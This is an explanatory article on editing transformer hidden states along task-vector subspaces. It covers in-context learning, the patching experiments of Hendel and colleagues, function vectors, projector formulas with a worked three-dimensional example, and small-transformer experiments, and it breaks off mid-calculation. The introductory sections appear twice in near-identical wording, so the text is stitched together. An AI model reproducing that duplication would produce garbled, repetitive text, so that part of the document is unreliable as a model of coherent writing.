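# Editing transformer hidden states along task-vector subspaces during inference

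## Hidden states, in-context learning and task vectors

A transformer is a type of neural network and the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). While it runs, it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word of its input. These numbers carry information about the words themselves and about the task, such as whether the input calls for a translation or the name of a capital city. Editing hidden states along task-vector subspaces means changing the task information during a run while leaving the other information in place. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its outputs, and researchers use it largely to test whether certain directions in the numbers encode the task. If they do, moving the numbers along those directions should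 change which task the model performs and little else.

### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Poland →", a capable language model continues with "Warsaw". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and looks up a vector for each one. All these vectors have the same length, d, which is 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA 7B. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state, h. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so the hidden states of most interest in this prompt are those at the final arrow.

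A layer adds to the state it receives and does not replace it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, therefore describe the whole network as a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions:

h_mid = h + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

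An attention head compares the state at the current position with the states at that position and all earlier ones. It turns these comparisons into nonnegative weights that sum to one, multiplies each state by a learned matrix, and outputs the weighted average of the results. Information moves between positions only through attention, so anything the state at the final arrow contains about Tokyo or Poland arrived that way. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feedforward network") works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

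Modern models also normalise the state before each sublayer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Sublayers therefore respond much more to the state's direction than to its length. This affects editing because adding the same vector changes the direction of a short state more than that of a long one.

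After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply the unembedding to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which words already score highest at that point. This technique is usually called the logit lens.

### In-context learning

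The word "capital" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to infer the task from the first two pairs. Without them, "Polish" or "Europe" would be as reasonable a continuation of "Poland →" as "Warsaw". *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a model completed "Donald Trump, label:" with "President" when the intended task was to name the person's gender. Inferring a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

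Since the weights stay fixed, the inferred task has to be somewhere in the hidden states. It need not be anywhere compact, though. A transformer could in principle keep no summary of the task at all, and simply compare the query with each example at every layer, as a nearest-neighbour method does. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that models do something simpler. Write S for the examples, x for the query and T for the transformer. Their hypothesis was

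T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

where A is the work of the early layers, which compress the examples into a single vector θ = A(S), and f is the work of the later layers, which apply the rule in θ to the query. On this view θ is the same whatever the query, and the later layers have no further need of the examples.

### The experiment of 2023

An ordinary run of the model cannot test the hypothesis, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query. Hendel and colleagues separated them with two runs. The first run contained the examples followed by a dummy query, for instance "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →". They recorded the state at the last arrow after layer L and took it as θ. The second run contained only "Poland →". At layer L they overwrote the state at the arrow with θ and let the remaining layers finish. Copying a state from one run into another in this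 way is patching. The dummy query ensures that θ cannot contain anything about Poland, and the missing examples ensure that the later layers have only θ to go on. (They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, and it worked poorly.)

They ran this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, from changing letter case to translating words, in seven models of that period: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. They chose L for each model on separate development data, and the best choice fell at a similar intermediate layer across models. Averaged over tasks, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples and without the patch, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent. The country-to-capital results from Hendel and colleagues are typical:

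| Model | No examples | No examples, state patched | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The patch failed in some cases, which can't be seen from the averages. Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with accuracy 0.76 when it had examples and 0.26 with the patch. In a few other cases, the patch had little room to improve accuracy. For example, LLaMA 7B picked the first item of a list with accuracy 0.87 without examples or the patch.

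A second test patched in a vector from a different task than the one the prompt's examples demonstrated. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from forming the gerund, the model produced the gerund with accuracy 0.95. For two other pairs of tasks, accuracy on the vector's task was 0.77 and 0.78. I think this is stronger evidence than the first test of what an ordinary run relies on, because the later layers could have used the examples and mostly did not.

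## Hidden states, in-context learning and task vectors

A transformer is a type of neural network and the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). While it runs, it holds a long list of numbers for every word of its input. These numbers carry information about the words themselves and about the task, such as whether to translate the input or name a capital city. Editing hidden states along task-vector subspaces means changing the task information in these numbers during a run while leaving the other information in place. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its outputs. Researchers use it largely to test whether certain directions in the numbers encode the task. If they do, moving the numbers along those directions should change which task the model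 performs and little else.

### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Poland →", a capable language model continues with "Warsaw". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors all have the same length, d, which is 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. They then pass through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA 7B). The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state, h. The model predicts the next word from the last position, so the relevant hidden states in this prompt are those at the final arrow.

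A layer adds to the state it receives and does not replace it. For this reason Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the network as a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions:

h_mid = h + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

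An attention head compares the state at the current position with itself and with the states at all earlier positions. It converts the comparisons into nonnegative weights that sum to one, multiplies each of these states by a learned matrix, and outputs the weighted sum of the results. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the state at the final arrow contains about Tokyo or Poland arrived there through attention. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

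Modern models also normalise the state before each sublayer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Sublayers therefore respond much more to the state's direction than to its length. This matters for editing because adding the same vector changes the direction of a short state more than that of a long one.

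After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which words already score highest there. This technique is usually called the logit lens.

### In-context learning

The prompt doesn't contain the word "capital", so without the first two pairs, "Poland →" could continue with "Polish" or "Europe" as reasonably as with "Warsaw". *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a model given "Donald Trump, label:" favoured "President" when the intended answer was "Male". Examples in the prompt show which answer is intended. Inferring a task from them, with no change to the weights,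 is called in-context learning.

Since the weights stay fixed, the inferred task has to be somewhere in the hidden states. It need not be anywhere compact, though. A transformer could in principle keep no summary of the task at all, and simply compare the query with each example, as a nearest-neighbour method does. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed something simpler. Write S for the examples, x for the query and T for the transformer. Their hypothesis was

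T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

where A is the work of the early layers, which compress the examples into a single vector θ = A(S), and f is the work of the later layers, which apply the rule in θ to the query. On this view θ does not depend on the query, and the later layers have no further need of the examples.

### The patching experiment of 2023

An ordinary run cannot test the hypothesis, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query. Hendel and colleagues separated them with two runs. The first contained the examples followed by a dummy query, for instance "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →". They recorded the state at the last arrow after layer L and took it as θ. The second run contained only "Poland →". At layer L they overwrote the state at the arrow with θ and let the remaining layers finish. Copying a state from one run into another in this way is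 patching. Thanks to the dummy query, θ cannot contain anything about Poland, and with the examples gone the later layers have only θ to tell them the task. (Blocking attention to the query, instead of using a dummy, worked poorly.)

They tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, from changing letter case to translating words, in seven models of that period: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. They chose L on separate development data, and the best choice fell at a similar intermediate layer across models. Averaged over tasks, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor patch, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent. For country to capital, the figures were these:

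| Model | No examples | No examples, state patched | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The patch failed on some tasks, which the averages don't show. Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with accuracy 0.76 when given examples, but only 0.26 with the patch. Other tasks left little room for improvement. LLaMA 7B already picked the first item of a list with accuracy 0.87 without examples or the patch.

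A second test patched in a vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. The examples put verbs into the past tense, while the vector came from a task that formed the gerund. The model produced the gerund with an accuracy of 0.95. For two other pairs of tasks, the accuracies were 0.77 and 0.78. This test is more relevant to ordinary runs than the first because the later layers could have used the examples but mostly did not.

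The vectors were also partly interpretable. When LLaMA 13B's country-to-capital vector was decoded with the logit lens, the top ten words included "capital", "cities", "Paris" and "Madrid". Pythia 12B's vector decoded to "the", "in", "a" and a run of single letters, yet patching still scored 0.58, compared with 0.82 with examples. A task vector can evidently work even when its top decoded words don't reveal the task.

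In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) later repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples transferred the task better. The two exceptions were counting tasks, where the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that examples in the prompt gave, so some tasks apparently do not fit into one vector. The choice of token also mattered. States at most other formatting tokens failed to transfer the task to another run, even though a simple linear classifier could identify the task from them.

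### Function vectors, in-context vectors and weight differences

In concurrent work, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built similar vectors from the outputs of individual attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then pasted these averages, one head at a time, into runs whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised it most, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J.

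Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors, which are built from contrasting pairs of texts. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) explains that one text in each pair shows the desired behaviour and the other does not, and that the vector summarises the difference between the model's hidden states on the two. The experimenter adds this vector at every layer and token position, whereas a function vector is added at a single layer. Both methods are forms of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs.

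Function vectors and in-context vectors work better on different tasks. Brumley and colleagues found that in Llama 2-Chat 7B, function vectors raised accuracy at capitalising words from 28.8 to 97.1 per cent, while in-context vectors raised it only to 66.5 per cent. When the task was rewriting negative reviews as positive ones, in-context vectors succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time, and function vectors did worse than no intervention.

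The term "task vector" has an older and quite different meaning. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning on a task from its weights afterward. The resulting vector has one entry for every parameter, billions in a large model, and adding it to a model's weights produces a new model. A vector in hidden-state space has only d entries, and adding it affects only the current run. Hendel and colleagues knew of the earlier use and borrowed the name because the motivation was similar. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, use "task vector" only for a direction in hidden-state space, and the term has that meaning from here on. They complain that competing definitions even within this sense have led to contradictory results.

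### Why replace only part of a state

Overwriting a whole hidden state worked in 2023 partly because the patch replaced the state at an arrow. The arrow is a formatting symbol, so the patch erased little useful information, and later attention heads could still retrieve the word "Poland" from its own position. Many sequences have no such position. In a Markov chain, for example, the next symbol depends on the current symbol and on a fixed table of probabilities, which the model has to infer. Every position holds a symbol needed for the prediction, so patching in a whole state from another sequence brings in that sequence's current symbol along with its table.

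*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a test that addresses this problem. The researchers copy only the output of one attention sublayer from a run on sequence A into a run on sequence B. They compare the model's predictions with those of two reference predictors. Both infer the table from A, but one applies it to A's current symbol and the other to B's. A match with the second would mean that the copied output carries the task but not A's current symbol.

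Hidden states also carry information about position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a design in which the initial state contains a vector for the token's position as well as one for the token itself. Llama and Qwen models instead handle position inside the attention calculation, but the average state can still change from one position to the next. A state taken from the end of a long prompt may therefore be unusual at the second token of a short one.

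The most troublesome unwanted information in a patched hidden state is the answer to the dummy query. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the logit lens to trace a question about Poland's capital through GPT2-Medium. The top word at the last position was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the MLP of layer 19. A whole state from late in the network would therefore contain the dummy query's answer, "Rome" in the example above, and this is probably one reason why patching works best at middle depth. Merullo and colleagues also took only the MLP's update and substituted it for the late MLP outputs in runs on nonsense prompts containing other countries. The average rank of the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd, and it came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent of cases the substitution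 had little effect. The operation "give the capital" could thus be separated from the country, though far from perfectly.

Another drawback of patching a whole state is that when the output changes, we cannot tell which part of the state was responsible. Whole-state patching may also be less effective than other interventions. On six tasks with no examples in the prompt, Todd and colleagues raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent by adding function vectors, but only to 9.5 per cent by adding the average of whole states, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. This suggests that much of a whole state is irrelevant to the task or interferes with it. The comparison does not show that whole-state patching is weak, because both interventions added a vector to the existing state, whereas Hendel's method replaced it.

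Cho and colleagues tested that idea without importing anything from a second run. They inserted a low-rank filter, a pair of matrices that lets through only a few directions of the state, and trained it to produce correct answers on prompts without examples. In Llama 3.2-1B, the filter raised accuracy on film-review sentiment from near zero to 0.88, so the task information was already in the state, mixed with information for other tasks. Because the training used the correct answers, however, the subspace that the filter finds reflects their wording as well as the task. Retraining only the filter's second matrix switched the output from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B" with accuracy 0.84, while retraining only the first gave zero accuracy.

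Yan and colleagues turn the idea of separable parts into a definition. In small transformers that they trained on dice rolls, regression problems and Markov chains, a state after a long context is approximately

h ≈ μ + θ + ν

where μ is the mean state at that position, θ the task vector and ν a vector for the current token. Here θ is no longer a whole state, as it was for Hendel, but an average over many states of the same task, minus the overall mean. At the end of the context, task and current token together accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the states at every layer they reported. The sum is less accurate in late layers. In the last layer of the Markov-chain model, about half of the variation between combinations of task and token came from their interaction, which simple addition cannot express.

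When the context is too short to determine the task, a mixture of several task vectors, weighted by their coefficients, replaces θ. The task vectors span the task subspace. An edit can change the coefficients within this subspace and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged, so that the state keeps its information about the current word and position when the task changes.

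## The edit as an equation, with a worked example

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Imagine a model that has learned three tasks, with this mean state and these task vectors:

μ = (0, 0, 1)

θ₁ = (2, 0, 0)

θ₂ = (−1, √3, 0)

θ₃ = (−1, −√3, 0)

Partway through a prompt, the model's hidden state is h = (1.1, 0.52, 4). The task vectors lie in the plane of the first two entries, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The third entry encodes everything else, such as the current word. The edit should make the first two entries encode a different mixture of tasks and leave the third unchanged.

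### Splitting the state

In this example it is obvious which entries encode the task. In a trained model the task subspace usually lies at an angle to the axes, so a single entry can contain both task information and other information, and separating them takes a matrix. Let Θ be the matrix whose K columns are the task vectors. The projector onto their span, in the form that Yan and colleagues use, is

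P = Θ(ΘᵀΘ)⁺Θᵀ

The factors of P act on a vector from right to left. Θᵀ takes the dot product of the vector with each task vector. (ΘᵀΘ)⁺ corrects those K numbers for the overlap between task vectors, and Θ uses the corrected numbers as weights to build a vector in the task subspace. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. ΘᵀΘ has no inverse here because the task vectors sum to zero, so its rows, (4, −2, −2), (−2, 4, −2) and (−2, −2, 4), also sum to zero. For these task vectors, P keeps the first two entries of any vector and sets the third to zero.

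Applying P to the centred state h − μ splits it in two:

h − μ = P(h − μ) + (I − P)(h − μ)

(1.1, 0.52, 3) = (1.1, 0.52, 0) + (0, 0, 3)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The first term is the task part, and the second is the orthogonal remainder.

Because (ΘᵀΘ)⁺ corrects for overlap, the task vectors need not be at right angles. Vectors that sum to zero cannot all be at right angles, since at least one of the others has to point partly away from θ₁ to cancel it. In the example, each pair is 120 degrees apart. In a Markov-chain model that Yan and colleagues trained on three tasks, the cosines between the task vectors were −0.41, −0.44 and −0.64, or angles of about 114, 116 and 130 degrees. Adding up the projections onto θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ without correcting for overlap would give (1.65, 0.78, 0) for the task part in the example, which is 1.5 times as long as it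 should be.

The task averages also need to be centred. Before μ is subtracted, the averages for the three tasks are (2, 0, 1), (−1, √3, 1) and (−1, −√3, 1). These span all three dimensions, so a projector built from them would return every vector unchanged and leave no remainder to preserve. Subtracting μ reduces the span to the plane in which the tasks differ. The mean can be a large part of a state. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, Yan and colleagues found that hidden states share a large common direction whatever the input. The mean also varies with layer and position, so each edit needs the μ for where it is applied.

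The projector splits the state by direction, which does not perfectly separate task information from information about the current word. Suppose the current word contributes (0.3, 0, 3) to the example state instead of (0, 0, 3). The projector then puts the 0.3 in the task part, and any edit of that part erases it. An edit preserves the current word completely only if the word's vector is at right angles to the task subspace.

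### Reading off the coefficients

The coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the weights that rebuild the task part from the task vectors. Because the task vectors sum to zero, adding the same number to every weight does not change the resulting point. For example, (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (1.7, 1.3, 1) give the same point. Requiring the weights to sum to one makes them unique.

Yan and colleagues compute the coefficients in two steps. The first is a least-squares fit with weights that sum to one. They replace β₃ with 1 − β₁ − β₂, which leaves an ordinary fit with two unknowns:

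h − μ − θ₃ ≈ β₁(θ₁ − θ₃) + β₂(θ₂ − θ₃)

(2.1, 2.25, 3) ≈ β₁(3, 1.73, 0) + β₂(0, 3.46, 0)

The first entry gives β₁ = 0.7, and the second then gives β₂ = 0.3, so β₃ = 0. No weights can reproduce the 3 in the last entry, which has no effect on the answer. Taking the dot product of h − μ with each task vector separately and dividing by that vector's squared length would give (0.55, −0.05, −0.50), which is far off because the vectors overlap.

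The fit can return negative weights, which make no sense as a mixture. The second step therefore moves the weights to the nearest point of the task simplex. It subtracts the same amount from each weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the final weights sum to one. Weights of (0.7, 0.3, 0) stay the same, while (0.37, −0.03, 0.67) would become (0.35, 0, 0.65). This step makes the weights easier to interpret but hides that the original point lay outside the triangle.

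The coefficients also don't show how much of the state they describe. The state (2, 0, 50) has coefficients (1, 0, 0), which suggest complete certainty about task 1, although almost all of the centred state lies outside the task plane. Yan and colleagues therefore report the projection R² as well, which for a single centred state is roughly the share of its squared length that lies in the task subspace. It is 0.14 for the example state h and less than 0.002 for (2, 0, 50).

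### Setting the coefficients

The edit discards the task part, puts a chosen mixture in its place and adds the remainder back:

h' = μ + Σ α*ₖθₖ + (I − P)(h − μ)

With α* = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the new task part is 0.2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ + 0.6θ₃ = (−0.4, −0.69, 0). Adding μ = (0, 0, 1) and the remainder (0, 0, 3) gives h' = (−0.4, −0.69, 4). The formula doesn't use the old coefficients, so there is no need to calculate them first, and any state with the same remainder would end up at the same h'. The model then runs its later layers on h' as usual. The next layer first normalises the state, which can rescale the remainder too. Yan and colleagues made this edit at every position and drew α* at random from the simplex, while some later methods find α* by training.

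Compare this with the simplest kind of steering, which adds θ₃ to push the model towards task 3. The result is h + θ₃ = (0.1, −1.21, 4), with coefficients of about (0.37, −0.03, 0.67). Task 3 now has the largest weight, but task 1 still has more than a third, and the weight on task 2 is negative, so the state has left the simplex. When the task vectors sum to zero, adding θ₃ always raises the third coefficient by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3. Where the state ends up therefore depends on where it started:

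- From the centre of the triangle, (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), adding θ₃ leads exactly to the corner for task 3.
- From that corner, it leads to (−0.33, −0.33, 1.67), well outside the triangle.

Setting the coefficients to (0, 0, 1) moves any starting point to the corner, and repeating the edit changes nothing further.

Experiments with real models also show that the effect of an added vector depends on the starting state. Todd and colleagues added the same average state for each task to GPT-J on two kinds of prompt. It hardly helped on prompts without examples, but it raised average accuracy from 39.1 to 79.5 per cent on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. The average was uncentred, so adding it put a second copy of μ into the state. In the worked example, adding the average state for task 3, (−1, −1.73, 1), would turn the last entry from 4 into 5, so an edit meant to change only the task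 would also change the remainder.

An earlier experiment with mixtures avoided the second copy of μ by replacing the state instead of adding to it. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes how researchers took two whole-state task vectors from Llama-3 8B, V₁ for copying the first of two operands and V₂ for copying the second, and patched in

λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

for a range of values of λ between 0 and 1. Each vector contains μ, but the weights sum to one, so the mixture contains it exactly once. The patched model gave probability to both answers, and the balance between them changed with λ. Compared with prompts that mixed examples of the two tasks, however, the patch gave more probability to irrelevant answers, and the response to λ was less linear. This method has no (I − P) term, so it also overwrites the orthogonal remainder, which might explain part of the difference.

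The same researchers found that when prompts mixed examples from two tasks equally, the model's own states fell roughly on the line between the two task vectors. With an equal mix of three tasks, the states fell near the middle of the triangle formed by the three task vectors. This is the arrangement the simplex describes, although the researchers viewed the states in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks.

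### Removing, transplanting and adding

The same projector describes most of the other edits in this field. Here is what each does to the example state:

| Edit | Formula | Edited state | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (1.1, 0.52, 4) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) |
| Set the coefficients | μ + Σ α*ₖθₖ + (I − P)(h − μ) | (−0.4, −0.69, 4) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Remove the task part | h − Ph | (0, 0, 4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
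| Remove it twice over | h − 2Ph | (−1.1, −0.52, 4) | (−0.03, 0.37, 0.67) |
| Transplant from (−1, −1.73, 7) | h + P(h_source − h) | (−1, −1.73, 4) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Add a fixed vector | h + θ₃ | (0.1, −1.21, 4) | (0.37, −0.03, 0.67) |

The two removal edits are cases of h − γPh, where γ controls the strength. Projecting a vector that already lies in the subspace changes nothing, so PP = P, and the task part of the edited state is

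P(h − γPh) = Ph − γPh = (1 − γ)Ph

A γ of 0.5 halves the task part. A γ of 1 removes it, which moves the state to the centre of the triangle, where all tasks have equal weight. Above 1, the factor (1 − γ) is negative, so the task part reverses direction. In the original state, task 1 had the largest weight and task 3 had none. With γ = 2, task 3 has the largest weight and task 1 the smallest.

Yan and colleagues used values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 in their suppression experiments and describe the edit as over-subtraction rather than pure removal. At 2.5, the example's coefficients become (−0.22, 0.38, 0.83). A model may do badly after such an edit because of misleading task information as well as missing task information.

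Their suppression formula also uses h where the coefficient-setting formula uses h − μ. This makes no difference in the example, because μ has no component in the task plane. If μ were (0.5, 0, 1), suppression with γ = 1 would remove that 0.5 along with the task component. Measured from the new mean, the state would have coefficients of about (0.17, 0.42, 0.42), so it would no longer sit at the centre.

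A transplant takes the task part from another run, so it requires only a projector and no task vectors. The mean cancels in h_source − h if it is the same in both runs. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with consistent examples as the source. The edited run has the same query and format, but its examples do not agree on a task. The paper also uses the complementary edit, h + (I − P)(h_source − h), which replaces the remainder and keeps the edited run's own task part. In the worked example, this edit gives (1.1, 0.52, 7).

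Replacing P with I in the transplant formula gives h_source itself, which is the whole-state patch that Hendel and colleagues used in 2023.

### Estimating task vectors by averaging

All of these numbers were given in the example, but in practice researchers have to estimate μ and the task vectors from the model's own states. The usual estimate is a centred average over many prompts:

θ̂ₖ = (average state for task k) − (average of the K task averages)

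The hat marks an estimate. The subtraction removes whatever the tasks have in common, and the estimates always sum to zero. Differences between individual prompts mostly average out, so with 100 independent prompts the random error is about a tenth of what it is with one.

Yan and colleagues say that Hendel and colleagues built their task vectors by averaging, but each vector in the 2023 paper came from a single prompt. One prompt was enough because the vectors are fairly stable across prompts. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, with different examples and dummy queries each time, and vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

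Yan and colleagues averaged the hidden states of their small transformers over 1,024 sequences per task and a window of about 15 to 30 positions near the end of the context. Late positions are important because an early state is still a mixture of task vectors. Suppose the states used to estimate θ₁ had coefficients of only (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Their average would be 0.8θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ + 0.1θ₃, which equals 0.7θ₁, or (1.4, 0, 0). If the other two estimates shrank the same way, the estimated triangle would be 30 per cent too small. An edit to one of its corners would fall short of the true corner, and a state at the true corner for task 1 would get a coefficient of 1.29 instead of 1.

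Averaging does not remove differences between prompts that correlate with the task. A die that mostly rolls sixes produces sequences full of sixes, so its average state contains more of the vector for "six" than the other dice's averages do, and some of that ends up in the estimated task vector. The effect is probably small in the Markov-chain model, where an alternative estimator that first accounts for the current token steers the model just as well.

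### Choosing a layer, a position and a set of tasks

Each layer has its own mean, task vectors and projector. Yan and colleagues choose the layer where the projection R² is highest on prompts held out from estimation. In 12 pretrained models, this layer was between 41 and 71 per cent of the way through the network. Tang and colleagues instead patched whole states from consistent prompts into inconsistent ones, layer by layer, and measured how much accuracy returned. In Llama 3 8B they found almost no effect up to layer 14 and a steep rise after layer 21, and they chose layer 30 of 32. Yan and colleagues' criterion gives layer 13 for the same model. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, but their criteria also measure different things. R² measures how well the task vectors describe the states, while recovered accuracy measures whether the patch brought back the right answer, which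 a late state taken from the same query may already contain.

The best token position depends on the format of the input. In dice and Markov sequences, the model predicts the next symbol at every position, so Yan and colleagues could use any position. In the regression problems, where inputs and outputs alternate, they used only the input positions, because the model predicts outputs there. For pretrained models, they wrote each example as "word: answer" and took the state at the colon after the query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions work in which combining states from several layers and several arrow tokens gave better task vectors than using the last arrow alone.

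The choice of tasks determines which tasks can receive weight and limits the dimension of the subspace. K task vectors that sum to zero span at most K − 1 dimensions, so three tasks give a plane, however large the model is. If someone analysed the example using only tasks 1 and 2, the subspace would shrink to a line, and the edited state with coefficients (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) would come out as (0.5, 0.5). These coefficients would not show that task 3, the dominant task, was missing, but the projection R² would, because it would be zero.

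The model also has to be able to perform the chosen tasks. Before estimating any vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, Yan and colleagues tested candidate tasks with 20 examples in the prompt and picked three with high accuracy and different kinds of answers: English to French, antonyms, and present to past tense. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard for the vector itself. A task vector counts as formed only if inserting it into a prompt without examples brings performance close to what the model achieves with examples, and above what it achieves with neither examples nor the vector.

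## Setting the task mixture in small transformers

An edit that sets the coefficients to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) should produce the output for that mixture, but nobody can calculate what that output is in a pretrained language model. For example, no word is the correct answer to a prompt that is one-fifth English to French, one-fifth antonyms and three-fifths past tense. Yan and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on artificial data, for which probability theory gives the right prediction for every mixture, and compared the edited models' outputs with those predictions.

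### Three worlds with known tasks

The experiments use three artificial worlds with three tasks each. Every training sequence comes from one randomly chosen task and has no task label, so the model has to infer the task from the sequence alone.

The simplest world consists of biased dice. A task is a six-sided die with its own probabilities for the six faces, and a sequence is 128 rolls of one die. In the second world the tasks are Markov chains. Each is a 6 × 6 table of probabilities, with one row for each current symbol, and a sequence has 192 symbols. The third world is linear regression. A task is a list of six weights, w, and a sequence alternates between inputs x, which are lists of six random numbers, and outputs

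y = w·x + noise

for 64 pairs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The researchers drew the tasks at random before training and kept them fixed. All the models have hidden states of 128 numbers and two attention heads per layer. The dice and Markov models have six layers, and the regression model has 16. Training took 10 to 50 minutes on one graphics card. The layers of a six-layer model contain about 1.2 million weights, several thousand times fewer than LLaMA 7B.

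Earlier work has used similar data. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) proposed mixtures of Markov chains as a minimal setting for studying in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), a transformer trained on a mixture of regression tasks made almost exactly the same errors as the ideal Bayesian predictor. That result concerns outputs, so it doesn't show how the model stores its estimate of the task. Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a source with a changing, unseen state. A linear readout of the residual stream recovered the running probabilities of each state. Yan and colleagues also change such probabilities and check the effect on the output.

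### A posterior worked out by hand

After a few rolls, the best summary of which die is in use is the Bayesian posterior, which gives a probability for each die. Suppose there are two dice, equally likely at the start. Die A lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, and die B is fair. If the rolls are 6, 2, 6, the posterior for A is the probability of these rolls with die A, divided by the sum of their probabilities with A and with B.

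| Rolls so far | Probability with A | Probability with B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| 6, 2 | 0.05 | 0.0278 | 0.64 |
| 6, 2, 6 | 0.025 | 0.0046 | 0.84 |

The first six favours A by three to one. A two is more likely with the fair die, so the posterior for A falls, and the second six raises it again. The best prediction for the next roll weights each die's own probabilities by the posterior. The chance of another six is then

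0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.167 = 0.45

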